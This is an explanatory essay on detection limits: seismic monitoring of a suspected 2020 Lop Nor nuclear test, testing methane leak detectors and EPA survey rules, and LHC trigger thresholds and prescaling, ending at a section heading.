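The ground is never quite still, so every seismic station has a noise floor. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the CTBTO's standard detector. It compares the average amplitude over a short stretch of the record with the average over a longer one, and declares a signal when the ratio crosses a threshold. Some stations are arrays of many seismometers placed some distance apart, and a computer adds up their readings. With 16 seismometers, the detection threshold can in theory fall to a quarter of a single seismometer's, by the same square-root rule that applies to repeated Geiger counter counts, though the gain is smaller in practice.

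A signal at one station isn't enough to locate an event reliably. The usual procedure is to search for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts then review the result and enter the event in a bulletin. Many small events never reach the bulletin. Kitov estimates that for the region around Lop Nor, it is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. For 22 June 2020, it contained one event from the area he studied, of magnitude 3.87, at 10:38 UTC. This is probably the magnitude 4.1 event that CSIS found in US records, since the times agree to the minute. Its location was based on 19 wave arrivals. The disputed event was more than one magnitude unit weaker, and each unit means a tenfold difference in wave amplitude.

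According to Osugi, NORSAR found that only a station in Kazakhstan had detected the tremors. A single array of seismometers can still give a rough location. The order in which a wave reaches the seismometers gives its direction, and the delay between fast and slow waves gives the distance. But at 720 km, an error of only 5 degrees in the direction would move the source by about 60 km. US officials place the event at the test site, while Osugi puts the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 km away from it. NORSAR says that nobody can locate the event precisely.

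Analysts need a stronger signal to identify a tremor's source than to detect the tremor, because they have to measure several parts of the signal separately and compare them. According to *Science*, the monitoring network can spot blatant violations but can't distinguish low-yield tests from earthquakes or non-nuclear blasts.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so it mainly produces compressional waves (P waves), which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, one side of a fault slides past the other, producing strong shear waves (S waves), which move the ground at right angles to their direction of travel. Analysts therefore divide the amplitude of the P waves by that of the S waves. A high ratio suggests an explosion, though analysts judge what counts as high by comparison with known explosions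 and earthquakes from the same region.

The Lop Nor signal had strong P waves compared with its S waves. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, agreed that the P-to-S ratios were consistent with an explosion but stressed to NPR that the signal was weak and recorded at a single station.

The number of stations matters because an earthquake doesn't send the same mixture of waves in every direction. If a station lies where the S waves are weak and the P waves strong, an ordinary earthquake will look like an explosion. With stations on several sides, analysts can check whether the ratio of P to S waves is high at all of them.

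A weak signal creates a different problem. Suppose the P waves are three times as strong as the noise and the S waves are too weak to see. The analyst knows only that the P-to-S ratio is above roughly three. If explosions in the region typically have ratios around eight and earthquakes range up to four, the signal could be either. A signal ten times as strong would make the S waves visible and probably identify the source.

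A magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site on 27 February 2022 produced waves roughly 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared records from around the world, a range that nobody had for the 2020 event. The waveforms in central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The signals at stations in China, Europe and Australia were weaker relative to the noise, probably because of the direction in which the earthquake sent its waves.

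Even a perfect ratio would show only that there was an explosion, not whether it was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told *Science* that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the tremor. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, also considers a large conventional blast possible and doesn't rule out that US analysts misread incomplete data. It still gives the US claim some weight because authorised members of Congress have not disputed the underlying intelligence assessments.

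### One event or two

Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", but the CTBTO reported two events. The difference could matter because an underground explosion leaves a cavity that may soon collapse and cause a second tremor. But two small earthquakes in quick succession are also fairly common.

Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, prefers the first explanation. He describes two clearly distinguishable explosions, which goes beyond the CTBTO's wording, and then interprets the second signal as a collapsing cavern. He concludes that neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast would leave such a signature, although NORSAR did not rule out earthquakes.

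The published coordinates don't fit a collapse either, because they are about 60 km apart and a cavity collapses where the explosion made it. This is weak evidence against a collapse, because with one station and such faint signals, the error in each position could be as large as the distance between them. If the errors are that large, the record also can't place the event at the test site.

### Decoupling

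When a bomb explodes in a tight hole, it crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas can expand first, so the pressure on the walls is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and far less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. This reduction is called decoupling, and it is usually expressed as a factor, the actual yield divided by the yield that an explosion in a tight hole would need to produce the same signal.

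The method works best in a spherical cavity. The highest recorded factor is 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. The report's expected range for rock is 20 to 40. Kitov gives only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions. China's past tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock, so the figure for salt probably doesn't apply.

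Kitov estimates that such a cavity would need a radius of about 20 metres to hide a yield of about 1 kilotonne, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of material. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, 5 kilotonnes would need a radius of about 34 metres. Excavation on that scale may be visible from above. Satellites have photographed new tunnels and drilling rigs at Lop Nor, but similar construction has taken place at the US and Russian sites, according to Rombach.

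### How large was it?

Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, so a small error in magnitude becomes a larger proportional error in the yield. The conversion also depends on the rock. For a normal explosion, Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, and Rombach gives a US State Department estimate of 10. Dando told NPR that the yield might be tens of tons. Multiplying NORSAR's range by each decoupling factor gives the following yields.

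| Setting | Decoupling factor | Yield from 3 tonnes | Yield from 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large cavity | 1 | 3 t | 15 t |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 15 to 30 t | 75 to 150 t |
| Cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 120 t | 300 to 600 t |
| Best result in salt | 70 | 210 t | 1,050 t |

The same record therefore fits anything from 3 tonnes to about 1 kilotonne, a 350-fold range, or 200-fold without the figure for salt. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cavity, which nobody outside China can check. Yeaw himself said it was "impossible" to tell the size of the explosion from the seismic data, according to Jewish World Review.

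Rombach multiplies 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get a yield of 200 to 400 tons. He argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical blasts in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled in a cavity, and a cavity of the necessary size would be the main reason to suspect a nuclear test. The argument therefore needs separate evidence for the cavity. Rombach's evidence is the second tremor, which could also have been an earthquake.

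If the tremor was a nuclear test, what China could have learned from it depends on its size. According to the National Academies, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield designs. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kilotonne could also help a country improve implosion designs, in which explosives compress the nuclear material. The Lop Nor event could fall in either range.

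### An opponent who knows the threshold

Unlike a weak radioactive source, a government planning a secret test can adapt to the detector. It can look up the CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes and choose a yield, a type of rock and a cavity that will keep the signal below it. The share of ordinary events that the network detects is therefore a poor guide to the share of deliberately hidden tests it would detect.

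The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The United States takes this to mean any explosion that involves a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Some banned explosions will therefore always be too weak for any seismic network to identify.

An evader can also choose when to test. NORSAR (2002) reports that waves from a large earthquake can significantly reduce the network's detection capability for tens of minutes. A government with a device ready in the ground could wait for such an earthquake, although it couldn't know when one would come and would have to fire quickly.

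Evasion still carries risks, because the evader doesn't know exactly how well the cavity will work. The National Academies called this uncertainty a difficult technical challenge. If a government plans a 5-kilotonne test and expects the cavity to reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 30, the explosion should look like about 170 tonnes. If the actual factor is only 7, it will look like more than 700 tonnes, well above the level at which the CTBTO can identify a test. The government can reduce this risk by testing a smaller device, but it will learn less from the test.

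A country testing in secret also can't be sure who else is recording. The CTBTO publishes its detection threshold, but individual countries often have more capable monitoring systems, as Rombach notes, and their thresholds may be secret. Someone may also detect the test later by reanalyzing old recordings with a better method.

### How anyone knows what the network can detect

The simplest way to estimate a detection limit for Lop Nor is to scale down from a known explosion. NORSAR (1994) reported that a Chinese test produced a signal 1,231 times as strong as the noise at NORESS, an array more than 5,000 km away in Norway. NORSAR inferred that the array would still detect an event about 2.5 magnitude units weaker. The waves from such an event would be about 316 times smaller, so the signal would still be nearly four times as strong as the noise. Both Chinese tests in 1994 had magnitudes of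 5.8 or 5.9, so the array's limit for Lop Nor was probably about 3.3 or 3.4.

A network's detection threshold depends on the noise at each station and the number of stations that must detect an event. The noise changes with time, and analysts have to guess it for planned stations. NORSAR developed a method that continuously estimates the magnitude of the largest event that could have occurred at a chosen site without showing up in the data. This upper limit is more useful than a report of "nothing detected", which could mean that nothing happened or that the noise was high.

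NORSAR's *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002) used recordings of known tests to work out how signals from the Chinese site would appear at each station. Individual arrays had thresholds between magnitude 3.2 and 3.8, while the combined network's threshold was about 3.0 or slightly lower. The June 2020 event was smaller than that, but one station recorded it.

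They then tested the method by scaling recordings of four earlier events down to magnitudes 3.0 and 3.5 and adding the resulting eight signals to a day of real data. The system flagged six. The other two were clearly visible in the data, and analysts would have found them by checking every peak above the threshold, of which there were at most 10 to 15 a day. On a quiet day the system flagged nothing, and on another day it reacted to two large earthquakes far from China.

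Six out of eight is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 35 to 97%. NORSAR called the results preliminary because it had calibrated most of the stations with only one or two events. It had also planted the signals at only some of the stations, so the full network might have done better. NORSAR says that methods it developed for estimating network capability have since become part of daily operations at the CTBTO's data centre.

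Planting scaled-down recordings tests detection well but identification poorly, because they keep the original's frequencies and ratio of P to S waves, which may differ in a real small explosion in a cavity. Two of the four recordings also date from 1999, after China's last acknowledged nuclear test. Researchers would have to set off a small decoupled explosion to find out whether analysts would recognise it.

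### What could close the gap

The United States did something close to this on 30 September 2026. Its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), and the Energy Department said the aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes it as an imitation of a decoupled nuclear blast. Because the experimenters know the size of the charge and the shape of the tunnel, they can measure how much the cavity weakened the waves and whether it changed their ratios. The results will apply less well to other kinds of rock or cavity shapes.

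More stations near Lop Nor would make weak events easier to detect, locate and identify. The waves would reach them stronger, recordings from several directions would give a better location, and an unusual wave ratio at one station would be easier to recognise as a fluke. China's own network may already have recorded the 2020 event at close range.

Better processing can also find weak signals in existing data. In waveform cross-correlation, a computer slides the recording of an earlier event along the new data and looks for a matching shape. This can sometimes find a signal weaker than the noise, and Kitov says it lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. But the earlier event must have been close to the new one, within several kilometres for stations in the same region. Known test sites suit the method well. Liang cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory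 that past recordings could allow detection there down to a few tons or less.

Kitov applied it to the area around Lop Nor for 21 to 23 June 2020, because the news gave a date but no time. He used 76 earlier events as templates and found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, and Kitov doesn't claim that any was a nuclear test. Looser settings would have produced more candidates. In *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026), they raised the average on quiet days from 28 to 198. Improving detection without improving identification would add more events that, like the one at 09:18, can be detected but not identified.

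Radioactive gases can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves can't. The CTBTO has air-sampling stations, and the United States has a suitable aircraft, Constant Phoenix, but nobody has announced a finding for June 2020. A decoupled test in hard rock may still be identifiable because, as Kitov points out, gas can escape through cracks. Salt holds gas in better and also muffles the explosion more. In either case, samples have to be taken early because xenon-133, one of the most useful gases, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. A new sample can no longer reveal anything about 2020.

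The treaty also allows on-site inspections. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending vibrations into the ground. The CTBTO planned to practise with such instruments in Namibia in 2026. But it can't send inspectors to China until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including China's and the United States'.

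Inspectors would also need to know where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 km across. The two positions the CTBTO gave for June 2020 are too far apart to fit inside one such area. Another provision calls for governments to give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. Osugi thinks such notices might have prevented the suspicion, but a chemical blast of the size NORSAR estimated would have been far below that threshold.

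## Methane leaks: testing detectors against known releases

Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over 20 years it warms the climate more than 80 times as strongly as carbon dioxide. The oil and gas industry loses it from wells, tanks, valves and compressors, partly through faults and partly because some equipment vents gas by design. Engineers can test a methane detector by releasing a metered amount of gas and comparing it with the amount the detector's operator reports. Testing is harder for seismologists, who would need to set off a small decoupled explosion to learn whether they could recognise one.

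### Four ways to look for a leak

Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, and most detectors rely on this. Satellites and many survey aircraft measure sunlight reflected from the ground, and analysts look for spots where those wavelengths are unusually faint. Other aircraft use a laser instead of sunlight. A fixed sensor monitors one site continuously. A worker can also walk around the equipment with an infrared camera that shows escaping gas as a cloud.

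| Method | Smallest leak (kg an hour) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite designed for methane | 100 to 200 | Published estimates |
| Aircraft | 1 to 10 | Release tests and published estimates |
| Fixed long-distance laser | Well below 2.5 | Release test |
| Handheld camera, close up | 0.06 to 0.1 | Regulatory requirement |

The satellite figures are for GHGSat, a Canadian company's fleet. McLinden (2024) found that the company's stated detection limit of 100 kg an hour was possible only over flat, reflective ground, and that 180 kg an hour was more typical. One aircraft laser system has a detection limit of 1 to 3 kg an hour. In a May 2026 test for the company Flyscan, a newer aircraft system had a 90% chance of detecting methane released at 5.9 kg an hour, according to P&GJ's *Flyscan passes independent METEC methane detection test* (2026), which reports the company's own announcement.

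*Long Distance Continuous Methane Emissions Monitoring with Dual Frequency Comb Spectroscopy* (2020) describes a fixed laser system that passed blind tests and then ran at a working gas storage site. Its detection limit was far below typical emissions. An earlier study had found that devices leaking more than 2.5 kg an hour caused 90% of total emissions. The camera figures come from a 2008 EPA table, so they show what a camera had to be able to detect. A tired operator on a windy day may do worse.

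The most sensitive methods cover the least ground. A camera operator has to stand near the equipment, and the United States had about 674,000 active oil and gas facilities in 2021. The satellite Tanager-1 can image up to 250,000 square kilometres a day, but nearly all of those facilities leak too little for it to detect. A company relying only on satellites would miss most of its leaks, while one relying only on cameras could leave a huge leak running for months between visits.

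### How much lies below each limit

How much the small leaks matter depends on their total emissions. In *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions*, Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025) estimated this total from 1,901 ground measurements made with methods that can detect about 0.1 kg an hour. They sorted the measurements by facility type, used them to assign a random emission rate to every facility in the country, and repeated this 500 times.

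| Facilities emitting less than | Share of total emissions |
|---|---|
| 10 kg an hour | 30% |
| 25 kg an hour | 50% |
| 100 kg an hour | 70% |
| 200 kg an hour | 79% |

By this estimate, a satellite with a detection limit of 200 kg an hour would miss about 80% of the emissions even if it photographed every site under a clear sky. An aircraft with a limit of 10 kg an hour would miss 30%.

Other researchers say that a small fraction of "super-emitting" sources causes most of the emissions. This can be true even if satellites miss most of those sources. Half of the national total of about 1.67 million kg an hour comes from facilities that each emit more than 25 kg an hour. There can be at most about 33,000 of these, or 5% of all facilities, and most of them emit too little for a satellite to detect.

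The share of the largest leaks in this estimate is uncertain for two reasons. Fewer than 1% of facilities emit more than 100 kg an hour, so a sample of 1,901 that mirrored the country would contain no more than about 19 of them. Williams and colleagues also removed measurements that they could attribute to certain short, very large releases, which would tend to understate the share. Most of the authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter methane rules.

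A second method avoids this sampling problem by measuring a whole region. Thousands of leaks that are individually undetectable still raise the concentration of methane in the air above an oil field, and some instruments can measure that combined excess. If T is the region's total emission rate and P is the sum of all the individual leaks found above a limit, then

share below the limit = 1 − P/T

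If a region emits 100,000 kg an hour and surveyors can find leaks that account for 30,000, the remaining 70% comes from leaks below the detection limit. The calculation doesn't show where those leaks are, so nobody can use it to send out a repair crew. It is also sensitive to errors in the estimated total. If the true total were 80,000, the share would be 62.5%.

Measurements from the MethaneAIR aircraft attributed 71% of emissions in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico to leaks below 200 kg an hour, compared with 77% in the ground-based estimate. In Utah's Uinta Basin, the figures were 88% and 92%. Agreement is worse in Appalachia, where the ground-based estimate puts 20 to 30% more of the emissions below 200 kg an hour than an aerial campaign did. Two thirds of the large sources the campaign found there were unrelated to oil or gas, so analysts had to guess how much of the total to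 subtract. Estimates differ most for the smallest leaks. Data from the same campaign, covering several basins and including other kinds of sources, implied that 65% of emissions came from sources below 10 kg an hour, more than twice the ground-based figure.

Estimates of the total loss also differ. Williams and colleagues calculate that the industry loses 2.4% of the gas it produces, more than double what EPA's inventory implies. Gas Outlook reports that Stanford researchers estimated the loss at almost 3% after nearly a million aerial measurements in six regions.

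### The probability-of-detection curve

A limit such as 5.9 kg an hour is one point on a curve showing the share of leaks a detector finds at each size, which rises gradually from almost none to almost all. Testers plot the curve by releasing gas at many known rates, without telling the detector's operators when or how much, and recording which releases the detector finds.

*Single-blind test of airplane-based hyperspectral methane detection via controlled releases* reports such a test of an aircraft system from Kairos Aerospace. Over four days in California, testers made 200 releases of 18 to 1,025 kg an hour, and Kairos found 182. The testers divided each release rate by the wind speed, because a wind twice as fast spreads the same gas through twice as much air.

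| Release rate divided by wind speed (kg an hour per metre per second) | Releases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 8.3 to 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Above 15 | 173 | 173 |

The next step is to fit a smooth S-shaped curve. A common choice is the logistic function

P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

where x is the size of the leak, m is the size at which the detector finds half of them, and s sets how gradually the curve rises. A proper fit uses every release separately, but m = 11 and s = 1.1 match the table well enough to show how it works. Setting P to 0.9 and solving for x gives the 90% point:

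x = m + s × ln 9 = 11 + 1.1 × 2.2 = 13.4

The detection limit is about 27 kg an hour in a light wind of 2 metres per second and about 80 kg an hour at 6 metres per second. A limit quoted without the wind speed could therefore be off by a factor of three.

Recall at the bottom of the curve is hard to estimate. If the aircraft really had a 20% chance of finding each of the smallest releases, it would still miss twelve in a row about 7% of the time, so the test can't show whether it was unable to detect them or could detect them only some of the time. Recall at the top of the curve is much more certain, because the aircraft found all 173 releases there, which puts its true recall very probably above 98%.

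Distance also shifts the curve. According to *Machine Vision for Natural Gas Methane Emissions Detection Using an Infrared Camera* (2019), the 50% and 90% detection limits of handheld cameras follow a power law, growing in proportion to the distance raised to a fixed power. If that power were 2, stepping back from 5 metres to 10 would quadruple the smallest leak an operator could reliably see.

Flyscan's aircraft made 128 passes with one false alarm, but all within two days, and passes on the same afternoon share much the same wind and sunlight. The company's 90% detection point could be quite different in another season, which the test didn't cover.

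### A year of blind releases under satellites

A team from Stanford and the University of Michigan spent all of 2025 testing satellites, as described in *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*. They released gas for about ten minutes as a satellite passed over a desert site, at rates up to roughly 1,250 kg an hour. On about a third of passes they released nothing. After each quarter, the analysts had 30 days to say which images showed methane and how much, before anyone told them the answers. Twelve satellite systems and fifteen teams of analysts took part. These are some of the results for images that the teams could use:

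| Satellite | Analysts | Releases found | False alarms when nothing was released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1 | Carbon Mapper | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat | GHGSat | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| GHOSt | Orbital Sidekick | 18 of 29 | 2 of 31 |
| Sentinel-2 | Kayrros | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| Sentinel-2 | Momentick | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| Sentinel-2 | Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |

Sentinel-2 is a European land-mapping mission with no dedicated methane instrument. Seven teams analysed its images. The three in the table used largely the same images, but their recall ranged from 17 to 76%. Much of the gap comes from how readily each team declared a detection. Orbio Earth found the most releases but also flagged more than half of the images with no gas, so an alarm from its method was weak evidence of a release. If the test had not included passes with no release, Orbio Earth would have looked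 like the best of the three.

Across the trial, AI-based methods gave false alarms on 19% of blank scenes, compared with 4% for other methods. The difference was statistically significant only for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, another land-mapping programme, where the methane signal is faintest.

GHGSat's score of 47 out of 51 leaves out passes that produced no usable image. Of 107 scheduled observations, clouds spoiled 42 and the satellite took no image on another five. Detection was also easier than usual because the site was sunny, the ground was uniform and the analysts knew exactly where to look. SRON, a Dutch space research institute, noted faint traces at the release point that it would not have reported with confidence in ordinary monitoring.

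The researchers therefore also examined 762 plumes that Tanager-1 had found in the Permian Basin. Small leaks should outnumber large ones there, but the satellite had recorded far fewer plumes of 100 to 200 kg an hour than of 200 to 300, and about as many of 200 to 300 as of 300 to 400. They concluded that the satellite probably misses some leaks once the rate falls below 200 to 400 kg an hour, despite its perfect score in the test. This kind of check requires a good estimate of how common leaks of each size should be, but it can be done without known releases.

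### When looking again helps

The formula for several independent detectors also applies to repeated surveys with one detector. If each survey has a chance p of finding a leak, n surveys will find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 20% chance becomes 59% after four surveys and 93% after twelve. A company can therefore make up for a mediocre detector by using it often, provided that the results of the surveys are independent of each other.

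Suppose an aircraft finds 60% of the leaks of a certain size on each flight. If it missed the rest because of gusts, three flights should find 94%. But if the other 40% are under roofs that block its view, three flights will still find 60%, and so will thirty. The two cases look identical after one flight. A second flight on another day would separate them, because in the first case it would find 60% of the leaks that the first flight missed and in the second it would find none. (To know what was missed, someone has to check the sites with a better method.)

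Real misses have both temporary and lasting causes. Wind and cloud change from day to day, so waiting a week gives a satellite a new chance. Dark or hilly ground doesn't change, so a satellite that can't detect a leak against it will have the same trouble next month. Some sources also emit only part of the time, and repeated visits are the best way for a periodic survey to catch them. Repeated surveys don't help with a leak far below the detector's floor, because when p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of surveys.

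### How EPA trades sensitivity for frequency

EPA's 2024 methane rule requires camera surveys or similar close inspections at many sites, but lets operators use another technology if they survey often enough. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Table 1 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60* lists the options for sites that would otherwise need quarterly camera surveys, and *Table 2 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60* covers well sites and production facilities with lighter inspection requirements. The limits are the leak rates, in kilograms an hour, that a technology must detect with 90% probability. The looser limits in brackets are for operators who add a yearly camera survey.

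| Surveys | Sites with quarterly camera duty | Sites with lighter duty |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Not allowed | 1 |
| Three times a year | Not allowed | 2 (10) |
| Quarterly | 1 | 5 (15) |
| Every two months | 2 (10) | 15 |
| Monthly | 5 (15) | No separate entry |

EPA accepted less sensitive detection for more frequent checks even before the rule. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Table 1 to Subpart A of Part 63* (2008), it required a sensitivity of 60 grams an hour for checks every two months and 100 grams an hour for monthly checks.

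Flyscan's 5.9 kg an hour would be slightly over the limit of 5 for monthly flights at a site in the first group. If the site also had a yearly camera survey, flights every two months would be enough. The camera can detect leaks too small for the aircraft, though such a leak might run for nearly a year before anyone found it. No satellite in the trial comes close to meeting any of these limits.

Whether a monthly survey with a detection limit of 5 kg an hour is as good as a quarterly one with a limit of 1 kg an hour depends on the leaks. In a hypothetical field, the new leaks in a year include large ones totalling 100 kg an hour and small ones of about 3 kg an hour each, totalling 20 kg an hour. The quarterly survey finds every leak, on average a month and a half after the leak starts. The monthly survey finds the large leaks after half a month on average. The small leaks are below its limit,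 and two assumptions about them give very different results.

| Programme | Small leaks | Methane lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, limit of 1 | Found at the next survey | 131 tonnes |
| Monthly, limit of 5 | Missed every time, and last a year | 212 tonnes |
| Monthly, limit of 5 | 30% chance at each survey, independently | 78 tonnes |

The monthly programme has the same 90% point in both cases, but it performs much worse in one and much better in the other. If the small leaks totalled only 5 kg an hour, it would be the better programme even when it missed all of them.

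Analysts use computer simulations to compare real programmes across many leaks of different sizes. One simulation, the Fugitive Emissions Abatement Simulation Toolkit (FEAST), generates leaks on imaginary sites, applies a detection method at set intervals, repairs whatever the method finds and adds up the gas lost. Ravikumar and colleagues used it in 2018 and concluded that a detection limit of 0.1 to 1 kg an hour would capture essentially all emissions, so greater sensitivity would add little. The estimate by Williams and colleagues supports this, since facilities emitting between 0.1 and 1 kg an hour account for only 4.5% of their total.

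Such a simulation can be no more accurate than the list of leak sizes it uses. In a 2024 study cited by Williams and colleagues, Xia and colleagues combined aerial surveys of four basins with modelling of the smaller leaks. They found significantly more sources of 1 to 10 kg an hour than in the distribution that EPA had used. A simulation with too few leaks of that size will make frequent surveys with a less sensitive detector look better than they are. The result depends just as much on whether detections are independent from one survey to the next. A simulation that draws a new random number for every leak at every survey assumes that no leak is permanently hidden under a roof, and the 78 tonnes for the monthly programme in the example follows from that assumption.

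### The rule in late 2026

The 2024 rule has a separate Super Emitter Program for the largest leaks. Certified outsiders, including satellite operators, could report any release of 100 kg an hour or more, and the site's owner would have to investigate. EPA has postponed the program's start to 22 January 2027. On 29 October 2026 the agency proposed abolishing the program and changing other parts of the rule, with comments open until 16 December, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had told a rally that he was "officially terminating" the regulations, WUWM's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) reported. The 2024 rule nevertheless remains law until EPA finalises a replacement. A federal appeals court is also considering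 whether the earlier delays were legal. At a hearing in October its judges were sceptical of EPA's reasons, according to Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026).

Besides ending the programme for the largest leaks, the proposal would loosen standards for one of two groups of lower-emitting sites, as Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions To Oil And Natural Gas Methane Standards* (2026) explains. One of these groups is wells that produce no more than 15 barrels of oil equivalent a day. Such sites emit only about 1.3 kg an hour on average, but there are about 542,000 of them, and Williams and colleagues attribute 44% of national emissions to them.

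EPA estimates that the changes would save $45 billion. It says that part of the Super Emitter Program lacks a proper legal basis and that the program would add little, because the rule's other requirements should prevent large releases. National Law Review's *EPA's Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) notes that it is unclear how many of those requirements the same proposal would weaken or remove.

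## Particle colliders: keeping a sample of what falls below the threshold

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) get only one chance to record each collision, whereas an aircraft that misses a methane leak may find it on the next flight because the leak is often still there. The LHC is a 27 km ring near Geneva in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide inside large detectors. Most of the debris is well understood, but a few collisions might produce an unknown particle or a known one that decays in a rare way. Two of the detectors, ATLAS and CMS, search for a wide range of these events, though their electronics discard nearly every collision within microseconds.

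### From 30 million crossings a second to a few thousand

The protons travel in bunches that can meet every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some places in the beam are empty, so the actual rate is almost 30 million (CMS Collaboration, 2024, *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment*). When two bunches cross, about 50 pairs of protons collide, and the detector records them together. A full CMS record of one crossing takes about a megabyte, so keeping every record would mean writing 30 terabytes a second.

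A system called the trigger selects the crossings to keep in two stages. The first, Level 1, uses custom electronics to process coarse data from the fastest parts of the detector. It has about 4 microseconds for each crossing, and it can pass on only about 100,000 crossings a second because the detector can't send out its full data any faster. The second stage, the high-level trigger, uses computers to reconstruct the particles from the full data. At ATLAS, it has about 60,000 processor cores and typically takes 300 milliseconds per crossing, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026).

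| Stage | CMS, per second | ATLAS, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bunch crossings | Almost 30 million | Up to 40 million |
| After level 1 | About 110,000 | About 100,000 |
| After the high-level trigger (standard data) | 1,700 | About 3,000 |

These rates are from the run that began in 2022. Neither trigger is selecting collisions now, because the LHC shut down at the end of June 2026 for a four-year upgrade (Ware, 2026, *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030*). After the upgrade, a single crossing may contain as many as 200 collisions, so both experiments need new triggers (RMF24, *CERN wyłącza Wielki Zderzacz Hadronów. Nadchodzi HiLumi LHC*).

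### What a threshold set by bandwidth hides

A quark or gluon knocked out of a proton turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. One common trigger adds up each jet's momentum at right angles to the beam, and the total is called H_T. Physicists give H_T in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit they also use for mass (a proton's is about 0.94 GeV). In 2022 the standard CMS trigger required an H_T above 1,050 GeV.

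Bandwidth determines this threshold. Ordinary collisions produce far more jets at low momentum than at high momentum, so the rate of crossings rises steeply as the threshold is lowered. If that rate were inversely proportional to the fifth power of the threshold, lowering the threshold from 1,050 to 350 GeV would multiply the rate by 3⁵, or 243.

Suppose an unknown particle with a mass of 600 GeV decays into two jets. If it is produced almost at rest, the jets share its 600 GeV, so H_T can't be much higher than that. The standard trigger would discard practically all of these particles, while a particle of 1,500 GeV could pass easily. The threshold therefore creates a blind spot for light particles, and running the collider for longer does not remove it. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the same problem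 for general-purpose triggers, whose high momentum thresholds severely limit how much new physics they can detect at low energies.

Kitov could search seismic recordings from June 2020 years later because the stations had kept them. At the LHC, an event that the trigger rejects "can never be recovered" (Vami 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). A physicist who thinks of a new signal in 2027 can therefore look for it only in the crossings that the trigger kept under earlier criteria.

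### Prescaling: one crossing in N

The simplest remedy, called prescaling, is to run another trigger with a lower threshold and record only one in every N crossings that pass it. Suppose 10,000 crossings a second have an H_T above 350 GeV, and there is room to record 10 of them. With N = 1,000, the trigger accepts every thousandth one, whatever else it contains. At ATLAS, the processor that issues the final level-1 decision applies the prescales, so the computers don't process the crossings dropped there.

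Each recorded crossing represents 1,000 that occurred. If physicists find 400 recorded crossings in a narrow band of H_T, about 400,000 occurred, with an uncertainty of 5% (the square root of 400 is 20, which is 5% of 400). That is precise enough to measure how often ordinary collisions produce jets.

It is much less use for finding a new particle. Such a particle would show up as S extra crossings on top of a background of B, and what counts is how S compares with the background's random scatter, √B. Prescaling divides both S and B by N:

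(S/N) / √(B/N) = (S/√B) / √N

If an experiment keeps only one in every 1,000 events below the threshold, a signal among those events would fall from five standard deviations above the background, the usual standard for claiming a discovery, to only 0.16.

### What a random sample can count

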